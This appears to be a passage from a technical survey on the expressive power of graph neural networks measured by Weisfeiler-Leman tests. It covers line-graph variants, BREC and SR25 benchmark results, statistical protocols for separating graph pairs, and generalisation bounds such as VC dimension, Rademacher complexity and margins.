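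Low levels of the test lose information on line graphs even where Whitney's theorem applies. In the line graph, an edge between nodes of degrees a and b has a + b − 2 neighbours, so colour refinement starts from the sum of the two degrees. The complete bipartite graph with parts of two and six nodes has 12 edges, each joining a node of degree 2 to a node of degree 6. The octahedron also has 12 edges, each joining two nodes of degree 4. Both line graphs therefore have 12 nodes of degree 6, so colour refinement cannot separate them, although the original graphs have eight and six nodes. Yang shows that such failures also occur between graphs with the same number of nodes, and that oblivious 2-WL has the same weakness.

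The position reverses one level higher. Oblivious 3-WL (folklore 2-WL) is strictly stronger on the line graph than on the graph itself for connected graphs other than Whitney's two exceptions, the triangle and the three-edge star. The result extends to disconnected graphs that have no isolated nodes and neither exception as a component. Yang used the proof checker Lean to formalise the proof that moving to the line graph loses no distinguishing power. The move also gains some power, since the test separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph only when run on their line graphs.

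The proof uses the matrix B that has a row for each node, a column for each edge and a 1 where the node is an end of the edge. Its product with its transpose is

$$B^\top B=2I+A_L$$

where $A_L$ is the adjacency matrix of the line graph. The stable colours of folklore 2-WL on the line graph determine products of matrices built from them. The proof uses these products to recover the degrees at the ends of each edge and then the colours of pairs of nodes in G, working outwards from adjacent nodes to more distant ones. Colour refinement determines no such products, so this reconstruction fails at the lower levels.

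The pair built on $K_5$ and the pair built from designs on 13 points show that running this test on the line graph is incomparable with running oblivious 4-WL on the original graph, so moving to the line graph is not equivalent to going up one level. It is not known whether the higher levels also keep all their distinguishing power on line graphs.

The folklore form stores Θ(m²) pairs of edges and combines Θ(m³) triples of edges in each round. On the 100-node graph, it needs 22,500 vectors and 3.4 million combinations. Folklore 2-WL on the nodes needs 10,000 vectors and a million combinations, and folklore 3-WL needs a million vectors and 100 million combinations. The advantage over folklore 3-WL disappears on dense graphs. Yang found that oblivious 4-WL ran faster than the line-graph test on strongly regular graphs with 25 nodes of degree 12. These graphs have 150 edges, so the line-graph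 test stores 22,500 pairs of edges. Folklore 3-WL, which has the same power as oblivious 4-WL, stores 15,625 triples of nodes.

### Choosing a variant

For a sparse graph and a task about rings, the local test on pairs is a sensible starting point because it counts cycles of up to seven nodes at every node and edge. If n² vectors don't fit in memory, the next options are connected tuples or coarsened copies. If the task requires counting 4-cliques, N²-FWL and the line-graph test can do so without storing triples of nodes. In the table, orders of growth omit constant factors, T is the number of clusters, and $m_T$ is the number of edges between clusters in the coarse graph.

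| Variant | Vectors stored | Work per layer | Distinguishing power | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGAN | n | $m+\sum_v d_v^2$ | detects triangles, but at most colour refinement on graphs without them | large sparse graphs where triangles matter |
| connected k-tuples | order n at bounded degree | order n at bounded degree | grows with k, but can miss rings with more than k + 1 nodes | large sparse graphs with small patterns |
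| coarsened copies | Tn | $Tm+n\,m_T$ | depends on clusters and marking | graphs too large for n² vectors |
| marked copies without exchange | n² | nm | between colour refinement and the local test on pairs | ring counts for whole graphs |
| local test on pairs, or marked copies with exchange | n² | nm | between colour refinement and folklore 2-WL | ring counts at nodes and edges |
| local folklore test on pairs | n² | nm | between the local test on pairs and folklore 2-WL | sparse graphs that need more than the local test |
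| local test on k-tuples | $n^k$ | $n^{k-1}m$ | between folklore (k−1)-WL and folklore k-WL | small sparse graphs that need k ≥ 3 |
| N²-FWL | n² | (n + m)² | above the local folklore test, and separates some pairs that folklore 2-WL misses | 4-cliques in sparse graphs |
| folklore test on pairs of edges | m² | m³ | above folklore 2-WL outside Whitney's exceptions, incomparable with folklore 3-WL | sparse graphs on which folklore 2-WL fails |
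| full folklore k-WL | $n^k$ | $n^{k+1}$ | folklore k-WL | small or dense graphs, or tasks that need a guaranteed level |

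## Checking a claim of extra power on hard graph pairs

Even if a theorem proves that a network can distinguish certain graphs, training may not find weights that do so, and the code may not meet the theorem's assumptions. A direct check compares the network's outputs on two non-isomorphic graphs that a known level of the test cannot separate. The check also needs renumbered copies of each graph, because rounding errors alone can make two outputs differ.

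Yang used three small pairs that make a good first screen: a 6-cycle and two triangles, an 8-cycle and two 4-cycles, and the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. In the folklore numbering, telling the graphs apart takes level 2 of the test for the first two pairs and level 3 for the third. If a design gives both graphs of a pair the same output whatever its weights, it cannot count triangles (first pair), 4-cycles (second pair) or 4-cliques (third pair). A network that separates a pair may still be unable to count that structure, since it may have detected some other difference between the graphs.

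### Test sets of known difficulty

*An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) reviewed the three test sets that most earlier papers had used. EXP contains 1,200 graphs, each made of a core and a planar component that only adds noise. The network has to decide whether the core encodes a satisfiable formula, but the cores come from only three substantially different pairs. CSL contains ten graphs, each with its nodes numbered in 15 different ways. Every graph is a ring of 41 nodes with extra links that skip a fixed number of nodes, and the network has to identify which of the ten it has been given. Colour refinement fails on both sets, while most recent networks score close to 100%. A perfect score therefore shows only that a network can distinguish some graphs that colour refinement cannot.

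SR25 consists of 15 strongly regular graphs with parameters (25, 12, 5, 6), which form 105 pairs. Folklore 2-WL gives all 15 graphs the same colour counts, so a network at that level can classify only one in 15 correctly, or 6.67%. Networks tend to separate either none of the pairs or all of them. Folklore 3-WL separates all 105 pairs in Yang's runs, so a perfect score doesn't show that a network is more powerful than folklore 3-WL.

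Wang and Zhang built BREC to give finer gradations, using 400 pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. For the Basic pairs, they ran colour refinement on all 11.7 million graphs with ten nodes, found 83,074 that shared their result with another graph, and drew 60 pairs from these. The Extension pairs come mostly from comparing ways of strengthening message passing, such as counting small subgraphs or marking nodes. The CFI pairs use the Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction on base graphs with three to seven nodes, and the largest graphs have 198 nodes.

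The table shows how many pairs folklore k-WL separates, according to Wang and Zhang for level 2 and Yu and colleagues for levels 3 and 4.

| Part of BREC | Pairs | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Regular: simple | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Regular: strongly regular | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Regular: 4-vertex condition | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Regular: distance-regular | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
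| Extension | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | 60 | 80 | 99 |
| Total | 400 | 270 | 380 | 399 |

Graphs with the 4-vertex condition are strongly regular graphs in which the number of edges among the common neighbours of two nodes depends only on whether those two nodes are adjacent. In a distance-regular graph, the distance between two nodes determines how many nodes lie at any given pair of distances from them. Level 2 fails on pairs of such graphs, as it does on strongly regular pairs, because the colour of two nodes never records more than the distance between them.

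### Telling a difference from rounding error

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change a floating-point sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Renumbering a graph's nodes changes the order in which the network adds numbers, so two copies of the same graph can get slightly different outputs.

Earlier papers often chose a small threshold, such as 0.0001, and counted two graphs as separated if the distance between their outputs was larger. When Wang and Zhang applied this rule to the Provably Powerful Graph Network (PPGN), the network appeared to separate 392 of the 400 pairs, although folklore 2-WL, the upper bound on its power, separates only 270. In 189 cases, the rule counted a graph as separated from a renumbered copy of itself. Raising the threshold to 0.1 still left 107 of these errors.

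BREC's own protocol, reliable paired comparison, measures the noise and judges the difference against it:

1. Train a separate network on each pair, with a loss that pushes the two output vectors apart.
2. Make 32 randomly renumbered copies of each graph, and compute the differences $d_i = f(G_i) - f(H_i)$ between the outputs, which are vectors with 16 entries.
3. Compute the statistic $T^2$ below from the 32 differences.
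4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with further renumbered copies of G in place of H. This is the reliability check.
5. Count the pair as separated only if the first statistic is above 72.34 and the second is below it.

The statistic is Hotelling's:

$$T^2 = q\,\bar d^{\top} S^{-1}\,\bar d$$

where q = 32, $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences and S is their covariance matrix. It is large when the mean difference is large compared with its scatter across copies. The threshold comes from a 5% significance test that assumes Gaussian noise. If the noise fitted that assumption, about one in 20 inseparable pairs would pass step 3 by luck, or six or seven of the 130 pairs beyond level 2.

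The reliability check guards against this for the whole run. Wang and Zhang accept a result only if no graph fails the check under any of ten random seeds, and then report the best seed, not the average. Under purely Gaussian noise, about 20 of the 400 checks would fail in each run. Runs can pass because, as Yang notes, BREC adds $10^{-7}$ to the covariance matrix, so rounding errors far smaller than that have little effect.

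Wang and Zhang also describe an adaptive threshold, the largest statistic among p groups of copies of each of the two graphs. They put its false-positive rate at $1/2^{2p}$, which treats the 2p comparisons as independent. They are not independent, because they all involve the same test statistic. If the pair is inseparable, the 2p + 1 statistics have the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the largest, so the rate is $1/(2p+1)$. With p = 10, this rate is about 5%, while their formula gives about one in a million.

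Yang uses a simpler rule that needs only four copies per graph. A pair counts as separated if the smallest distance between an output for G and an output for H exceeds the largest distance between outputs for copies of the same graph by at least 0.0027. Yang also tests two control pairs that a correct line-graph network cannot separate. One is a 6-cycle and its renumbered copy, and the other is the triangle and the three-edge star, which have the same line graph. Such controls are worth including in tests of any new network, since a program that separates them has a bug or an unintended input.

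Tie-breaking, like rounding, can make a program give different outputs for copies of the same graph. Franco, Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Message-passing graph persistence*, follow the components of a graph as its edges appear one by one. When components merge, the node with the largest vector stops representing a component. If two vectors tie, the program may choose either node, so a theorem is needed to show when the choice doesn't affect the output. Testing renumbered copies would reveal a tie-breaking rule that depends on the order of the nodes.

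### Scores on BREC

The best network in Wang and Zhang's comparison was I²-GNN, which runs message passing on subgraphs and separated 281 pairs. N²-FWL is the basis of N²-GNN, the network with which Feng and colleagues reached 287 in 2023. In September 2026, Yang's line-graph test separated 359 pairs on BREC and all 105 on SR25, and an untrained network modelled on it gave the same result on every pair. The highest score on BREC is 399, which Yu and colleagues reached in 2026 with the version of FloydNet that works on 4-tuples.

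| Test or network | Year | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| folklore 2-WL, the "3-WL" baseline | 2023 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| PPGN | 2023 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| KP-GNN (subgraphs) | 2023 | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 |
| I²-GNN (subgraphs) | 2023 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| N²-GNN | 2023 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 27 | 287 |
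| FloydNet on pairs | 2026 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| line-graph test, and its untrained network | 2026 | 60 | 139 | 100 | 60 | 359 |
| FloydNet on triples | 2026 | 60 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 380 |
| FloydNet on 4-tuples | 2026 | 60 | 140 | 100 | 99 | 399 |

Results by category are more informative than totals. KP-GNN separates five more pairs than the baseline overall, but it separates 56 more Regular pairs and 49 fewer CFI pairs, so it is not strictly stronger than the baseline. FloydNet separates exactly the same pairs as the baseline, which is better evidence of its k-WL level than an equal total would be.

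The only pair that none of these networks separates is in the CFI category. The level needed to separate a CFI pair equals the treewidth of its base graph, so the base graph of this pair should have treewidth at least 5, and colouring 5-tuples of nodes would be the next step. The line-graph test fails on one distance-regular pair and on 40 CFI pairs, the same 40 on which folklore 2-WL fails. FloydNet on triples separates 21 of these 41 pairs. BREC thus contains no pair that the line-graph test separates and folklore 3-WL does not, although such pairs exist.

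### Trained networks below their proven power

PPGN separated 37 fewer pairs than folklore 2-WL, although it is proven able to match that test. FloydNet on pairs separated all 270 pairs that the test separates, even though the only proven result is an upper bound on its power. Wang and Zhang measured the gap between network and test for many designs by also running each network's underlying test, which uses exact colours instead of learned vectors.

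| Network | Underlying test | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | 270 | 233 | 212 |
| local network on pairs | 267 | 216 | 58 |
| KP-GNN | 291 | 275 | 253 |
| I²-GNN | 301 | 281 | 267 |
| GSN (subgraph counts as features) | 254 | 254 | 254 |
| DropGNN (random node deletion) | 251 | 177 | 8 |

PPGN's shortfall is entirely in the CFI pairs, whose graphs are large and take several rounds to separate. Folklore 2-WL separates 193 pairs after one round, 217 after three and 270 after five. A three-layer network that simulates one round per layer can therefore separate at most 217 pairs, even if a theorem guarantees that a deeper version separates more. PPGN had five layers, so depth alone doesn't explain its score.

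Training helped most designs, and the local network on node pairs separated 158 more graph pairs with it. Yang's network needed no training, but it used sine activations, double precision and sums in a controlled order. These choices may matter as much as training when the aim is only to separate graphs.

Part of the measured gap may have other causes. To save memory and time, Wang and Zhang left out the 20 pairs with the 4-vertex condition and 40 CFI pairs when they ran I²-GNN. Its shortfall is exactly 20 pairs. They justified the omission by saying that such networks are weaker than their 3-WL baseline, but I²-GNN separates 50 Regular pairs that the baseline misses. Feng and colleagues likewise ran only 340 pairs. The listed limit of 251 pairs for DropGNN cannot be right, because the network separated 260 when Wang and Zhang raised its number of random samples from 100 to 1,200.

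A design that is stronger in theory can even separate fewer pairs in practice. N²-GNN separated 27 CFI pairs, while SSWL_P, a theoretically weaker subgraph network, separated 38. Feng and colleagues point out that their N²-GNN code left out one part of the aggregation that their theorem assumes.

### Identifiers, random features and precomputed features

Randomness and node numbers can also make a network give different outputs for copies of the same graph. Under the fixed threshold of 0.0001, DropGNN "separated" all 400 pairs, but it also separated all 400 graphs from their own copies. A classification task can hide this problem. In SR25, the training and test graphs overlap, so a network with node identifiers could memorise the 15 graphs without detecting any structure that is independent of the node numbering.

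BREC gives every node the same features, but its protocol can still assess a network that uses randomness. It compares how much the network's outputs differ between two graphs with how much they vary for each graph. *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) used BREC to test networks with identifiers and random features. The paper's own method, SIRI, beat the other random approaches in two of BREC's four categories.

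Precomputed features pass the reliability check if they don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, but they may account for a model's entire score. Marey and Laclau (2026), in *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks*, label each edge with the length of the shortest cycle through it and the number of such cycles. Comparing the two graphs' multisets of edge labels, without a network, gives a BREC score within one pair of their network's. In 90 pairs every edge has the same label, and the network separates none of these pairs, as their theorem predicts.

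Several other results show how much the input can contribute:

- Yu and colleagues raised FloydNet on pairs from 270 to 326 by adding features that the KP-GNN method computes beforehand. All 56 extra pairs are Regular.
- *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) more than doubled PPGN's Regular score by adding counts of patterns with up to five nodes. Some of these patterns contain a 4-clique, which needs level 3.
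- *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested encodings based on effective resistance, a distance that treats edges as resistors, and found that a single message-passing layer was enough for most pairs that only colour refinement misses.
- *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) compared graphs by numerical invariants alone. Four of them, including the graph's radius and the mean commute time of a random walk, separated as many BREC pairs as the full collection.

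Such features are legitimate, and they may need less computation than a higher-order network. To find the source of the power, one can compare the features directly, run colour refinement with the features as starting colours, and run the network without them. If colour refinement with the features already reaches the full score, the architecture has added no distinguishing power on these pairs.

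### Scores and levels that don't compare

Testing on all of BREC requires a separate training run for each of its 400 pairs, and some papers use only part of it. Raj and colleagues used the 219 pairs with at most 25 nodes, which include only one of the 100 CFI pairs. Their set-based test at level j = 3 separated 211 of the 219 pairs, or 96%. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, KC-SetGNN also separated 211 pairs, with the same number in each category, but it scored 53% because the percentage was calculated over all 400 pairs.

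*Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) tests only the first 260 pairs, because highly symmetric graphs made the full run too computationally demanding, and reports separating 56 of them. Those 260 include no CFI pairs, and folklore 2-WL separates 210 of them. *Enhancing the Utility of Higher-Order Information in Relational Learning* (2025) drops ten pairs with disconnected graphs, so its scores are out of 390. The safe comparison is to rerun the baseline on exactly the pairs that the new network was tested on.

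The two numberings of the tests cause similar confusion. Wang and Zhang call their baseline 3-WL, while *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks* describes PPGN's power as 2-WL. Both names refer to folklore 2-WL. A reader who doesn't know this would expect PPGN to score below the baseline, and would miss that the 37-pair gap means PPGN falls short of its proven power. Du and colleagues use the oblivious numbering when they claim to exceed 2-WL, so they are claiming only more power than colour refinement.

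Which graph pairs count as evidence for a claim of "more than 3-WL" depends on the numbering. Oblivious 3-WL cannot separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, so a network that separates them distinguishes a pair the test misses. Folklore 3-WL does separate them, so under that numbering the evidence has to come from other pairs, such as the 20 hardest CFI pairs in BREC.

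## Deciding whether the extra power helps on real data

A network can separate every pair of graphs in BREC and still predict no better than message passing on a real dataset, because colour refinement may already separate that dataset's graphs.

### How often colour refinement is the obstacle

Colour refinement makes it easy to compute the best accuracy that message passing permits on a dataset. We run it on all the graphs, group those with equal colour counts, and give every graph its group's most common label. No message-passing network with the same input and as many layers as refinement rounds can be more accurate than these labels, because it gives all graphs in a group the same output.

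Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, computed this ceiling for 11 classification datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. In ten of them, one round of 1-WL separated more than 94% of the distinct graphs from all others in the dataset. The exception was MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, where one round separated 32% and three rounds separated 96%.

*GRAPHTESTER* (Akbiyik, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to more than 40 datasets, to node predictions and to edge features. The table gives some of its ceilings in per cent. A dash means the paper lists no such features for the dataset.

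| Dataset | No features, 1 round | No features, 3 rounds | Node features, 3 rounds | Node and edge features, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 85.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 | – |
| MUTAG | 91.5 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| PTC_FM | 83.7 | 89.4 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| BZR_MD | 65.0 | 65.0 | 89.2 | 100 |
| Fingerprint | 53.0 | 53.7 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 88.6 | 89.6 | – | – |
| IMDB-MULTI | 63.3 | 63.9 | – | – |
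| Cora (labels of single nodes) | 31.4 | 94.7 | 100 | – |

Adding features often raises the ceiling more than adding rounds does. On BZR_MD, extra rounds don't change the ceiling, but edge features raise it to 100%. The network has to use the edge features in every layer, however, because Akbiyik and colleagues prove that merging them into the node features before the first layer gives a strictly weaker test.

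The ceilings on the two IMDB datasets are low for a different reason. Many of the graphs are isomorphic to others in the same dataset, and some of these copies carry different labels, which no level of the hierarchy can tell apart. Only 42% of the graphs in IMDB-BINARY and 19% of those in IMDB-MULTI have no isomorphic copy. Zopf reports that one round separates all the non-isomorphic IMDB graphs, but Akbiyik and colleagues found a small rise in the second round, which suggests that the first round fails to separate a few.

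ZINC, a standard set of molecules for regression, has no such obstacle. Without features, the lowest mean squared error that message passing can reach is 2.93 after one round and 0.025 after three. With atom types as node features, the lowest error is zero to four decimal places after one round. If a pair or subgraph network beats message passing on ZINC, it can't be because message passing is unable to distinguish molecules with different targets.

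### Why a high ceiling is not enough

If every graph in a dataset has different colour counts, each group has one member, and the ceiling is 100% for any labels, even random ones. A high ceiling therefore only means that a network could memorise the answers, while a low one proves that message passing must make mistakes.

Maskey and colleagues tested this by replacing more and more of the labels in three molecular datasets with random ones. The training loss of a message-passing network still went to zero, while the error on new molecules rose sharply.

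Most of the error on common datasets is the gap between the ceiling and the test accuracy. In *WL meet VC*, Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023) trained a five-layer message-passing network on NCI1. It reached 99.8% on the training graphs, which is also the ceiling, and 84.1% on new ones. Sometimes the network doesn't fit the training data either. On NCI109, one round permits 99.7%, and Zopf reached that with an ordinary perceptron on the colour counts, but a one-layer Graph Isomorphism Network reached only 88.1%. Better optimisation or a wider network might close that gap without changing the level.

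Zopf concludes that more expressive networks are unnecessary for good performance and that their better scores probably have other causes. The first claim goes too far, because a more expressive network may generalise better by directly representing a relevant quantity, such as the number of rings, even if colour refinement can already distinguish the same molecules by irrelevant details. The 2019 results of Maron and colleagues on NCI1 are consistent with this, since matrix products helped on held-out compounds even though colour refinement already separates the distinct compounds in that dataset.

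Extra parameters, added features or more careful tuning could also explain the results of such comparisons. Maskey and colleagues report that stronger networks have outperformed weaker ones on benchmarks where they separate no additional graphs, and that models that ignore the edges entirely have beaten elaborate graph networks on some tasks. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, warns that gains can come from weak baselines or favourable data splits, and observes that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed.

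### More power and the risk of overfitting

*Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, in learning theory, a network's distinguishing power both limits what it can express and measures how complex its class of functions is. A more complex class can fit more accidental patterns in the training data.

The VC dimension, one measure of complexity, is the size of the largest set of graphs to which the networks in a class can assign every possible combination of two labels. Message passing can't do this for the 6-cycle and the two triangles, since it always gives them the same label. Morris and colleagues prove that for graphs up to a fixed size with 0/1 features, the VC dimension of message-passing networks with L layers equals the number of graphs that L rounds of colour refinement can tell apart. The upper bound holds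 because two graphs that always get the same output can't both belong to such a set. The lower bound holds because a wide enough network can reproduce the colours, and its readout can then assign any labels to the different colour counts. The result carries over to networks on k-tuples and the corresponding tests.

For unlabelled graphs with six nodes, we can work out the numbers. There are 156 such graphs, and Akbiyik and colleagues found four pairs that colour refinement cannot separate:

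- the 6-cycle and the two triangles;
- two triangles joined by an edge, and two 4-cycles that share an edge;
- the complements of the first pair, where the complement of a graph has edges exactly where the graph has none;
- the complements of the second pair.

No graph occurs in two pairs, so the VC dimension of message passing is 152. Folklore 2-WL separates all 156 graphs, so its dimension is 156. With eight nodes there are 12,346 graphs and 350 failing pairs, so moving up a level also adds less than 3%. By this measure, the penalty for extra power is tiny. But the guarantee is nearly useless, because it would require about as many training examples as there are graphs.

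Morris and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks by adding layers, which lets colour refinement tell more graphs apart. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Layers | Different colour counts | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0 | 2,819 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Mutagenicity | 1 | 3,624 | 90.9 | 82.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 3 | 4,317 | 99.4 | 82.8 |
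| ENZYMES | 0 | 385 | 40.7 | 33.7 |
| ENZYMES | 1 | 595 | 66.7 | 52.3 |
| ENZYMES | 2 | 595 | 93.5 | 62.7 |
| MCF-7 | 0 | 11,533 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| MCF-7 | 3 | 27,048 | 92.1 | 92.1 |

On Mutagenicity, the gap between training and test accuracy grows with the number of different colour counts, as the theory predicts. But test accuracy rises too, so the larger gap is no reason to prefer the weaker network. The gap does not follow the count on ENZYMES, where the gap grows from 14 to 31 points between one and two layers while the count stays at 595, or on MCF-7, where the count more than doubles and no gap appears. With five layers on ENZYMES, widening the feature vectors from 4 to 1,024 entries also increased the gap, from 6 to 46 points, and more than doubled the test accuracy.

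Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, give a bound that depends on the actual sample. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its best network can match random labels of +1 and −1, on average over the labels. If the test divides m training graphs into p groups and the outputs lie between −1 and 1, this complexity is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{m}}$$

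This is because random labels largely cancel within a group. In a group of s graphs, the labels sum to about $\sqrt{s}$ in absolute value, and the network can only multiply this sum by its one output for the group. Adding up $\sqrt{s}$ over all p groups gives at most $\sqrt{pm}$, and dividing by m gives the bound. With 100 graphs in 25 groups, the bound is 0.5.

Carrasco and colleagues, who ran no experiments, conclude that more expressive networks carry a greater risk of overfitting, because a stronger test makes at least as many groups. This argument gives no reason to expect more overfitting on NCI1. Three rounds already divide its 4,110 compounds into 4,039 groups, which gives a complexity bound of 0.99. That bound is nearly uninformative, since the complexity can never exceed 1, and Zopf's count suggests that no distinct compounds remain for a higher level to separate.

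*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* describes the existing bounds as often vacuous in this sense and considers it an open question whether they are tight enough to guide the choice of architecture.

### When extra power widens the margin

A bound that only counts groups can never favour the stronger network. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler–Leman at the margin*, therefore use the margin, which measures how far apart the two classes lie. They turn each graph into a vector of its colour counts from every round and separate the classes with a flat boundary. If all vectors lie in a ball of radius r and the convex hulls of the two classes are at least 2λ apart, the margin is λ and the VC dimension is of order

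$$\frac{r^2}{\lambda^2}$$

whatever the number of colours. More power helps when it increases λ relative to r.

Their stronger test is colour refinement with extra starting labels that mark, for example, which nodes lie in a triangle. In the running example, plain colour refinement gives both graphs the same vector, so there is no margin. With the triangle label, all six nodes of the two triangles get one colour, and all six nodes of the 6-cycle get another. After scaling to length 1, the two vectors are perpendicular and $\sqrt2$ apart. The margin is about 0.71, and with r = 1 the ratio is 2.

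The same label can also reduce a margin. Suppose one graph consists of a triangle, a 4-cycle and five isolated nodes, and the other has 12 isolated nodes. After one round, colour refinement counts 5 isolated nodes and 7 nodes of degree 2 in the first graph, and 12 isolated nodes in the second. Scaled to length 1, the vectors (5, 7) and (12, 0) are 0.92 apart. The triangle label splits the 7 into 3 and 4, and the scaled vectors (5, 3, 4) and (12, 0, 0) are 0.77 apart. Splitting a colour that the second graph lacks adds no new contrast between the graphs, but it gives the colour they share more weight in the first scaled vector. With r = 1, the ratio rises from 4.8 to 6.8. Franks and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for larger graphs and any number of rounds.

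They also give a condition that guarantees the margin grows for a related method, which compares two graphs by counting the nodes they can match colour by colour. The condition is that the extra labels increase the squared distance between any two graphs of different classes more than between any two of the same class. A designer can check this on the training set before building a network.

Extra power can improve accuracy even when colour refinement already separates every pair of graphs in a dataset, which puts the accuracy ceiling at 100%. Franks and colleagues construct datasets in which one round of refinement separates every pair, and prove that a linear classifier on the colour counts still cannot separate the two classes. On 1,000 such graphs with 16 nodes each, that classifier scored 46.6% on new graphs and a trained message-passing network scored 47.9%, no better than guessing.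 With the right pattern as a starting label, both scored 100%.

In another experiment, the task was to predict the number of 4-cycles in random graphs with 20 nodes. The classifier received colour counts with or without a label for nodes in 4-cycles.

| Edge probability | Test accuracy without label | Test accuracy with label | Training accuracy with label | Margin with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
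| 0.05 | 92.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 98.2% | 100% | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 78.9% | 100% | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 7.3% | 100% | 0.002 |

A perfect fit to the label is always possible, but at the highest density it is almost pure memorisation. The margin can't fully explain this, since it is the same to three decimals in the last two rows. Denser graphs also have more distinct 4-cycle counts, so each count has fewer training examples.

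Results on real data were mixed. On PROTEINS without its node labels, adding the triangle label raised the linear classifier's training accuracy from 79.9% to 89.1% but lowered its test accuracy from 68.1% to 65.3%, and the margin shrank. On ENZYMES, adding labels for triangles and 4-cycles raised test accuracy from 34.1% to 40.6%, although the margin shrank slightly there too. The margin seems to predict the gap between training and test accuracy better than it predicts test accuracy.

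It is also unclear whether training finds a large margin in the networks people use. Franks and colleagues prove that it does for message-passing networks without nonlinear functions, under idealised training with infinitely small steps.

### Is the test the right yardstick?

Cui and colleagues object that the Weisfeiler-Leman tests measure only which inputs a network can tell apart, rather than which functions it can compute, as theory about other neural networks does. The approximation theorem of Geerts and Reutter connects the two for graphs of a fixed size, but it doesn't bound the width or depth a network needs. Cui and colleagues showed that computing even one round of the test exactly can require a very deep network.

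They also object that some papers credit a network with power that comes from its preprocessing, which may compute features that the test cannot compute at any fixed level.

A second weakness is that the test doesn't measure how much two graphs differ. It distinguishes a cycle of 100 nodes from the path left after deleting one edge, just as it distinguishes a cycle from a clique. Yet after three rounds, 94 of the path's 100 nodes still have the same colour as every node of the cycle. Real-valued features make this worse, since even the smallest difference in a measurement gives two nodes different colours. In their survey, Morris and colleagues raise a similar complaint about graph kernels, which count exact matches between substructures and can miss partial similarity.

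Graded distances overcome this objection. The Tree Mover's Distance, introduced by Ching-Yao Chuang and Stefanie Jegelka, is the minimum total change needed to turn one graph's collection of computation trees into another's. Maskey and colleagues extend this distance to stronger tests by replacing each graph with a transformed graph on which colour refinement simulates the test. For oblivious k-WL, the transformed graph is the tuple product graph, so the same construction yields both a network and a distance.

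They prove that a network's outputs on two graphs differ by at most a constant times this distance. Their bound on the error for new graphs grows with the network's complexity and with the distance from those graphs to the nearest training graphs. The bound assumes that nearby graphs tend to have the same label. A stronger test helps if its distance matches the labels better; otherwise it only adds complexity. The constant multiplying the distance contains a factor of $2^T$ for T layers, so the bound weakens quickly with depth.

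Their experiment on counting cycles is consistent with this. They trained networks of increasing power, from plain message passing up to a local folklore network on pairs. The lowest test error came from a network in the middle of that range, a message-passing network with cycle counts as extra features, while the strongest networks overfitted.

Other recent work replaces the yes-or-no result with distances. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) lists margins and covering numbers among the refinements of the VC results. A covering number is the number of small balls needed to cover all the inputs. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* mentions a 2025 distance by Amran and colleagues that gives generalisation bounds for sparse graphs of any size.

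A second reply is to describe a network by the patterns it can count. This is more useful for design, because a chemist can see directly which rings the network can count. Neither reply replaces the tests for proving that a network must fail.

### Cheaper routes past colour refinement

A single pattern or distance often supplies the missing information. Akbiyik and colleagues tried many such features as starting colours for colour refinement. The table lists how many pairs of graphs each one fails to separate.

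| Added feature or test | All graphs with 8 nodes (350 hard pairs) | Strongly regular, 25 nodes (105 pairs) | Strongly regular, 36 nodes (16,110 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| closeness (how near a node is to all others) | 202 | 105 | 16,110 |
| betweenness (how many shortest paths use a node) | 16 | 105 | 16,110 |
| number of 5-paths at each edge | 0 | 105 | 16,110 |
| number of 4-cliques at each edge | 247 | 0 | 309 |
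| folklore 2-WL | 0 | 105 | 16,110 |
| folklore 3-WL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The path and clique counts complement each other, so using both would leave at most 309 of all these pairs.

**Substructure counts** give the same values however the nodes are numbered, and they suit tasks where the relevant pattern is known. The designer has to choose the patterns, and counting them can take too long. Zopf could not count small patterns on several of the 11 datasets. Pattern counts work better as an addition to colour refinement than as a replacement for it. On their own, they allow at most 75.5% accuracy on NCI1.

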